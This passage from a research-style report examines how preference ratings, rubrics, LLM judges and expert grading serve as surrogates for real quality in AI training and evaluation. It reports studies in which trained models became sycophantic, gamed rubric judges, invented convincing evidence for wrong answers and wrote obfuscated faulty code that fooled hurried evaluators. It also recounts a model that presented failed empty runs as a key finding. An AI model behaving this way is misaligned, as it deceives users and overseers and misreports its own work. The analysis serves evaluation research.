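where β is the strength of the optimisation. If the model agrees 20% of the time before training, its odds of agreeing are 0.25. If raters prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons, those odds are 1.5. Training then raises the rate of agreement to 27% when β is 1, 65% when β is 5 and 94% when β is 10. The raters' preference is the same mild one throughout.

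Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. For roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average than responses that corrected the user. Picking the highest-scoring of many responses made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. So training on preferences can also reduce sycophancy if raters reward corrections.

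Most sycophancy may not come from preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training for three small open models. After learning to imitate example answers, but before preference training, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were afterwards. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. However, larger models that had themselves undergone preference training wrote many of the example answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also disputes the measurements, arguing that counting how often a model changes its answer confuses how strongly the user's opinion influences the model with how firmly the model held its original answer.

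These findings are compatible with OpenAI's explanation, because a model that is already sycophantic can become much more so when a new reward signal outweighs the one that discouraged sycophancy.

### Why the true score rises and then falls

Training a model on an imperfect rating usually helps at first, but too much of it can make the model worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so a large reward model replaced the human rater. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and used the large one to measure the true score. The true score rose, peaked and then fell, while the score being optimised kept rising. The researchers called this overoptimisation.

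One way to optimise is to generate many responses and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that

gain in true score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen responses have moved from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of a standard measure, the KL divergence), and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when d is a/2b and is back to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the formula gives:

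| Responses to choose from | Distance (d) | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but its formula has b × log d in place of b × d.

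Random errors in the reward model probably can't explain the fall. If the errors were well behaved, the true score would still rise, only more slowly than the ratings. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model will give longer answers higher scores even when they are far too long.

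Later methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that correcting for length did not fix it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that what matters is a reward model's accuracy among the very best responses, so its average accuracy can be misleading.

Collecting more ratings helps, but the gain grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the highest achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the gain by only about 40%. Collecting fresh ratings as the model changes should also help, because the reward model is then trained on the kinds of response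 the model now writes.

In these experiments, the rater's judgments counted as correct by definition, so errors could come only from the reward model's imitation of them. Human raters also make mistakes, and the same people would repeat those mistakes in new ratings.

### Wrong answers that people accepted

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on approval could mislead people as well as reward models. Small models were trained either to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. One reading model was trained on ratings of answers to such questions, and another on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated the simple checks that human evaluators tended to run. Paid evaluators then had three minutes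 to judge whether each reading answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and reward | Change in answers that evaluators approved | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

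The answers were hardly more correct than before. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. The programming model's faulty programs were harder to read, but they often passed tests that the evaluators had written and the model had not been shown.

The reading results are much weaker than they look. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the training questions were unanswerable. The reward model never received the passages, so it couldn't check whether answers were correct. The language model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could score well only by sounding right.

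When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only the version with general preferences and didn't repeat the human evaluations. The missing text doesn't fully explain the earlier fall in accuracy, because the newer model's accuracy didn't fall during training even without the text, though the model learned little. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same fault, since about a third of its problem descriptions were cut short. Wen and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence about badly informed raters than about RLHF in general.

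### Training on rubrics

Since 2025, developers have increasingly used LLM judges to score answers against rubrics and used those scores as rewards. Rubrics make the reward more specific, but a model can still exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions using either a weak judge or a strong one. At regular intervals, they used three leading models to check the criteria that the trained model had just started to get credit for.

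During training, the share of new medical credits that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15 and 21% with the strong judge. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which judges gave credit for information that was entirely absent from the response.

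A stronger judge didn't fix gaps in the rubric. After training with the strong judge, the three leading models compared the trained model's medical answers with the original model's. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, so adding material raised the score even when some of it was wrong. The final judges were also language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they may share blind spots with the judges used in training.

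*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes using a varying sample of a rubric's criteria during training, so that the model can't rely on any one of them. This could make the rubric harder to exploit, but faults that none of the criteria cover would still go unpenalised.

### Why a past validation can expire

Drug companies select compounds partly for their effects on surrogates such as blood tests, which is a mild form of training a model on ratings, but the chosen molecule then stays the same. The April update was one of several that OpenAI had made to GPT-4o in under a year, each involving new training. Evidence about ratings can therefore go out of date while the product keeps the same name, whereas evidence about a drug surrogate remains valid for the drugs that researchers tested, even if it may not apply to the next class.

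Suppose a typical past update raised a model's win rate by 10 points, 8 from better content and 2 from a more appealing style. If each point from content adds half a point to the success rate and style adds nothing, the update raised success by 4 points. The developer then starts training on the ratings. Style is easier to improve than content, so the next 10-point gain comes 2 points from content and 8 from style, and success rises by only 1 point. An evaluator relying on the earlier record would still expect 4 points. Clinicians' preference for longer answers is the kind of bias that could cause this error.

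Using different raters for training and evaluation helps only if they have different weaknesses. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the evaluators had not supplied the general preferences used to train the model, but they still accepted more of its wrong answers after training.

### Raters with time and sources

Careful experts should be much harder to fool than someone who clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after reading one reply. Optimisation helps the user once raters are right more often than wrong about a particular kind of mistake. In the example with the user's mistake, suppose raters who can check the facts prefer the correction in 60% of comparisons instead of 40%. With β at 5, training then cuts the model's rate of agreement from 20% to 3%, instead of raising it to 65%.

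The experiments mostly support this. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes for passages that would take about 15 minutes to read, while the people who established the correct answers had no time limit. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead, its accuracy improved and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Accuracy was also much higher when Chandna and colleagues' reward model had the source text. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, a stronger judge greatly reduced the false credits.

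Tools are not enough if the rater has little time or doesn't know what to check. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code and write their own tests, but after the model was trained they still accepted nearly half of its wrong programs. None of these experiments trained a model for long on ratings from human experts who had full sources and plenty of time, so they don't show how far a model could be optimised against such ratings before the ratings became unreliable.

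## How different ways of grading AI work measure up as surrogates

Experts can grade AI work by choosing between two deliverables, scoring the work against a rubric, deciding whether it is fit to use, or grading its errors by severity. An LLM judge can do any of these jobs in an expert's place, and an evaluator can time how long someone takes to correct the work. The table compares the six schemes.

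| Scheme | Picks up serious errors? | Do graders agree? | Open to polish? | Survives training against it? | Do its gains predict better outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | If graders notice them, but not how serious they are | Moderately | Yes, especially to length | Not with hurried graders | Weak and mixed evidence |
| Rubric score | Only those the rubric covers | Well on specific criteria | Less, but it can reward padding | Partly | Hardly tested with expert graders |
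| Fit-for-use decision | If graders notice them | Often poorly | Yes | Not with hurried graders | One suggestive case |
| Severity grading | If graders notice them, and it gives them more weight | Poorly in the few tests | Yes, if polish hides errors | Untested | Untested |
| LLM judge | Depends on its instructions and tools | Less with experts than experts do with each other | Yes, and it may favour its own style | A strong judge holds up better | Good signs at Nubank, none at Upworthy |
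| Correction time | Only those someone corrects | Not needed, but people's speed varies | Yes, if polish hides errors | Untested | Yes for labour saved, unknown for quality |

The last column matters most but has the least evidence, because few researchers have measured both grades and outcomes over a series of changes.

### Lawyers' preferences and rubric scores

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers grade work on the same 30 legal tasks using preferences and rubrics. One task, for example, was to rewrite a contract clause in a client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three versions of each deliverable, with instructions to make the depth, precision and judgement "excellent" in one, "good" in another and "intermediate" in the third. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences, and the researchers checked which method put the versions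 in the intended order.

The lawyers preferred the higher-level version 66.9% of the time, and a typical comparison took them 1.9 minutes. The higher-level version got the better rubric score only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half, and each score took 4.7 minutes.

Pooling the lawyers' judgements on each task widened the gap between preferences and rubrics. The average rank correlation with the intended order, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.908 for preferences and 0.150 for rubrics. Pooling helped preferences so much because each pair of levels had about 17 votes. If 17 independent votes are each right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time.

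The rubrics probably did badly because they didn't cover most of the differences between the outputs. Other lawyers had written them earlier to check for particular content, and about three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties. A rubric that covered depth and judgement might have done better.

However, the higher-level version was also longer in nearly every pair, so always picking the longer version would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues rewrote the lower-level versions to be longer than the excellent ones and had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again. The share of these pairs in which the lawyers preferred the excellent version fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

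If being longer helps a version as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for 13.3 of the 20.3 points by which the original rate exceeded 50%. The lawyers would then have preferred the excellent version about 57% of the time if both versions had been the same length. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, although the figures come from different sets of pairs. Some of the preference for longer versions may be legitimate, because a longer legal memo can cover more of what the client needs.

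The length problem also makes the rubrics look better. Since the higher-level version was almost always the longer one, a rate of 54.2% means rubric scores hardly favoured length. Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), an announcement by the company that recruited most of the lawyers, presents the result as a clear win for preferences and doesn't mention the length test.

Neither method has been shown to predict client outcomes, because no client used the documents. The "excellent" label reflects what the researchers asked the model to write, which may differ from what would help someone win a case or close a deal.

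The same strengths and weaknesses appear in other fields. Clinicians who saw a difference in harmlessness between two answers usually preferred the safer one, but a preference doesn't show whether the other answer was slightly worse or dangerous. Agreement among experts is moderate, and the lawyers matched their colleagues' majority choice 66% of the time. The April 2025 ChatGPT update, trained partly on users' quick preferences, made the model more sycophantic. The link between GDPval gains and business use was uncertain, and AI-generated research ideas lost their lead in ratings once researchers had carried them out.

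Bankers mostly agreed when grading specific pass/fail criteria. But in the few cases where two lawyers scored the same output, agreement between their total scores was only 0.44, where 1 is perfect. Training against rubrics has also produced padded, less accurate medical answers.

### Experts who disagree about the same output

In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a package of research instructions and tools improved AI models' work. Six models each planned an analysis of gene activity to predict which lung cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy. Two experts then scored the 21 outputs from 1 to 7 without knowing how the models had produced them.

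Outputs made with the package averaged 5.50 and the others 5.11, a difference of 0.39 points. The two experts' scores for the same output differed by more than that, 0.67 points on average, but this matters less when comparing group averages because errors in single scores partly cancel out. Given the spread of the scores, a study with about 30 outputs in each group could reliably detect a difference of 0.39. This one had 9 and 12, so chance could easily explain its result.

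The experts' agreement was −0.15, where 1 is perfect and 0 means that their scores for the same output are no more alike than their scores for different ones. Either the experts couldn't tell better outputs from worse ones, or the outputs were too similar to show much difference. More ratings would help only in the second case.

Yao and colleagues also collected ratings from people who knew biomedicine but weren't specialists. For one model, Kimi K2.6, the package raised these scores by 1.68 points but didn't change the experts' scores. Better organisation may have impressed raters who couldn't judge the analysis, but this result comes from only three outputs. The researchers work for the company that produced the package.

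### How close a grade comes to acceptance

Asking graders whether each version of the work is fit for use has a big advantage over asking which they prefer, because they can reject both. The main weakness is that graders apply different standards. Bankers often disagreed about how close a deliverable was to being ready to send, and software maintainers would have rejected some human-written code changes that their projects had already accepted.

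People can also accept work they should reject. According to Fortune (2026), the consulting firm Deloitte produced reports for government clients in Australia and Canada that were full of fabrications. Presumably somebody at Deloitte had judged both reports fit to send. Hurried programmers likewise accepted more of a model's wrong programs after the model had been trained.

Many benchmarks give partial credit instead of judging whether the work is acceptable, which can hide how much of it is usable. Suppose a report must meet 20 essential criteria, and a model meets each one 97% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 97%, but only 54% of its reports meet all 20 (0.97²⁰). If a new model meets each criterion 99% of the time, the average score rises by 2 points, while the share of acceptable reports rises to 82%.

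HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of health questions, does not closely measure whether people would accept an answer in practice. It awards points for meeting criteria written by doctors, so an answer can score well despite a serious omission. Results also depend on the choice of questions. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had doctors compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions and to questions that doctors had asked at work. A specialised medical tool led on accuracy by 14 points on the HealthBench questions and 25 points on the real ones.

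GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is stricter. By default, it grades legal and finance tasks pass/fail. Nearly every model scored zero in those two fields when the benchmark came out in November 2026 (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). Pass/fail grading is closer to real acceptance than partial credit is, because clients can't use half-correct contracts. But it can't show whether a new model is better than an old one if both score zero, so *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also reports results with partial credit.

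The top GDPx score rose from 12% to 19.3% within the month. SemiAnalysis chose tasks that current models mostly fail, so a score of 19.3% doesn't mean clients would reject 81% of that model's ordinary work. The score also counts a task as failed when a model's safety filters block it. That is unfair as a measure of ability, but it matches the experience of a customer who gets no work.

Epoch AI, a research group, has come closest to measuring real acceptance by testing models on its own staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. At 65%, Epoch would have rejected every deliverable or sent it back for revision.

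One experiment shows why the remaining criteria matter. GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these empty runs as a key finding about the models. A reader who saw only the write-up might have found it interesting and believed it.

Epoch also provides the one case in the table where a grade led to real use. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. This is encouraging, but Epoch itself set the standard, graded the charts and decided to use them.

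Two other benchmarks use work that clients paid for. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare AI work on freelance projects with the paid professional's version. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best model when the benchmark came out. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* describes a benchmark from the freelance marketplace Upwork, made from 322 jobs in which clients had accepted a freelancer's work. Freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and marked which ones were critical, but nobody asked the clients whether they would have accepted the AI's work.

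### Grading severity and timing corrections

GDPval's follow-up on GPT-5's losing deliverables separated slightly weaker work from catastrophic errors, a distinction that a win rate doesn't capture. Severity grading still depends on graders noticing the error, and they may disagree about how serious it is. In the Nigerian study, the academic doctors and the on-site doctors disagreed about whether the AI's comments had made care plans less harmful.

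Severe errors are also rare, so this kind of grading takes a lot of expert time. To detect a fall in the share of catastrophic deliverables from 1.8% to 0.9%, experts would have to grade about 2,600 deliverables from each model. GDPval's experts took 109 minutes per review, so this would take about 4,700 hours per model.

Evaluators can more cheaply estimate how many errors graders miss by planting known errors in sound work. If graders find 60% of the planted errors and report serious errors in 6 of every 1,000 ordinary deliverables, the true number is probably closer to 10 in 1,000. This assumes that the models' own errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. A model trained to avoid severity penalties might learn to make errors that are harder to find, though nobody has tested this.

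Correction time is how long a person takes to turn a draft into something usable. Measuring it doesn't require graders to agree, but people work at different speeds, so evaluators should assign drafts to them at random. Evaluators also need to time the work rather than ask people to estimate how long it took, since the developers in METR's study believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Patwardhan and colleagues measured how long experts took to review GDPval's deliverables but didn't time any corrections.

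If the goal is to save labour, shorter correction time is part of the benefit, but it can be a misleading measure of quality. Suppose one draft has five obvious faults that take 10 minutes each to fix, and another has a single hidden error that would take an hour. If the reviewer misses the hidden error, they spend 50 minutes correcting the first draft and no time correcting the second. Training a model to minimise correction time would then reward the second draft. Evaluators could reduce this problem by having a second expert thoroughly check a sample of the corrected work.

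### LLM judges and the experts they imitate

GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. These figures look high because even a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Under the assumptions that put each expert's accuracy at about 82%, the automated grader's accuracy would be about 75%. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably, for instance when they needed internet access.

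LLM judges did worse at ranking several systems in Feng and colleagues' clinical study. In the main part of the study, 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

The doctors rated the systems on five criteria, such as accuracy and quality of sources. Four systems form six pairs, so there are 30 pairs to put in order across the five criteria. The correlations below correspond to these numbers of pairs if there were no ties:

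| Judge | Average rank correlation with specialists | Pairs in the same order as the specialists' |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 19 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 12 of 30 |
| A jury of models | −0.07 | 14 of 30 |

GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which the doctors ranked last. Combining several models into a jury didn't solve the problem.

These correlations overstate the disagreement because they count reversing a near-tie as much as reversing a clear difference, and the doctors rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy. The LLM judges also generally agreed with the doctors that OpenEvidence was best. However, the doctors' ranking is not a neutral standard, because OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the surveys. The doctors may also have been influenced by length, as the lawyers were, since every system won more accuracy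 comparisons than it lost when its answer was longer.

A more capable judge doesn't necessarily agree more with experts. In JudgmentBench, GPT-5.4's ranking of the three quality levels had an average correlation of 0.38 with the lawyers' ranking when both used preferences. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the correlation was 0.61.

That doesn't make the smaller model a better judge, because agreement with experts doesn't measure whether the experts are right. Suppose experts compare 100 pairs of reports and choose correctly in 80. In the other 20, they choose the more polished report, which is worse because it has a hidden error. An LLM judge that always makes the same choice as the experts has 100% agreement with them but is right in only 80 pairs. A judge that finds every hidden error and is right in all 100 pairs has only 80% agreement. An evaluator who picked the judge by agreement would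 choose the one that misses the errors.

A trained version of GPT-4.1 predicted the test results of research ideas better than panels of experts, who did no better than chance. Its agreement with those panels would not have shown how accurate it was.

The alternative is to check grades against outcomes, but Yang and colleagues argue that this is hard in law. A strong brief can lose because the facts are against the client, so grades that seem to predict verdicts may only reflect which side had the better case. A firm could remove much of this problem by randomly choosing whether an old or a new model drafts each brief, so that both models get a similar mix of strong and weak cases. But it would need many cases, because the quality of the brief would explain only a small part of who wins.

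LLM judges are cheap enough to grade many changes, which is probably why most of the evidence that pairs grades with outcomes comes from them. The contrast between Nubank and Upworthy suggests that the choice of what to grade matters a lot. Artificial Analysis (2026) tries to separate different qualities in its benchmark of office projects by grading task success, analysis and presentation. If a new model gains only on presentation, the separate grades will show it.

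### A protocol for validating a grading scheme

The same procedure works for any of the six schemes, and most of it comes from the medical research on surrogates.

1. **Define the claim first.** Before collecting data, the evaluator writes down the outcome, the intervention class and the type of work. An example is "the customer's problem stays solved for seven days, for prompt changes to a support agent that answers billing questions". The evaluator also fixes who grades, how long they have, what files they can open and how ties count. Lawyers who spend two minutes on a comparison and GDPval graders who spend an hour are using different measurements.

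2. **Collect paired effects from many changes.** For each change, graders assess work from the old and new versions, while real users get one of the two at random. The set should include changes that looked unpromising, because a record made up only of highly rated changes can't show what lower ratings mean. With 10 changes and an observed correlation of 0.85, the 95% confidence interval goes down to about 0.47. The evaluator needs about 28 changes for the lower end to reach 0.7.

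3. **Correct for noise.** The evaluator applies Schultzberg's correction for random error, and measures grades and outcomes on separate pieces of work so that the two are less likely to share errors.

4. **Set a threshold and test it.** The evaluator calculates the smallest gain in grades that predicts a real benefit, and accepts less risk where mistakes cost more. They should calculate it without the last few changes, then check whether it would have led to the right decisions on those. Serious errors need their own limit, because a higher average can hide them. If experts find none in 300 deliverables, the true rate could still be about 1%.

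5. **Keep auditing.** The evaluator continues to measure outcomes for a random sample of the changes that the threshold would let through. They should repeat the validation if the developer starts training on the grades, changes the graders or the rubric, or moves to a new kind of change.

The hardest part is collecting enough outcomes. If about 60% of work succeeds, estimating a change's effect to within a standard error of 2 points takes about 1,200 outcomes for each of the two versions compared, or 72,000 for 30 changes. A large customer-support team could collect that many during its normal work, but a bank that advises on a few dozen mergers a year could not. The bank would have to use an outcome that is quicker and less noisy than the merger's success, such as whether the client's own analysts later find a material error.
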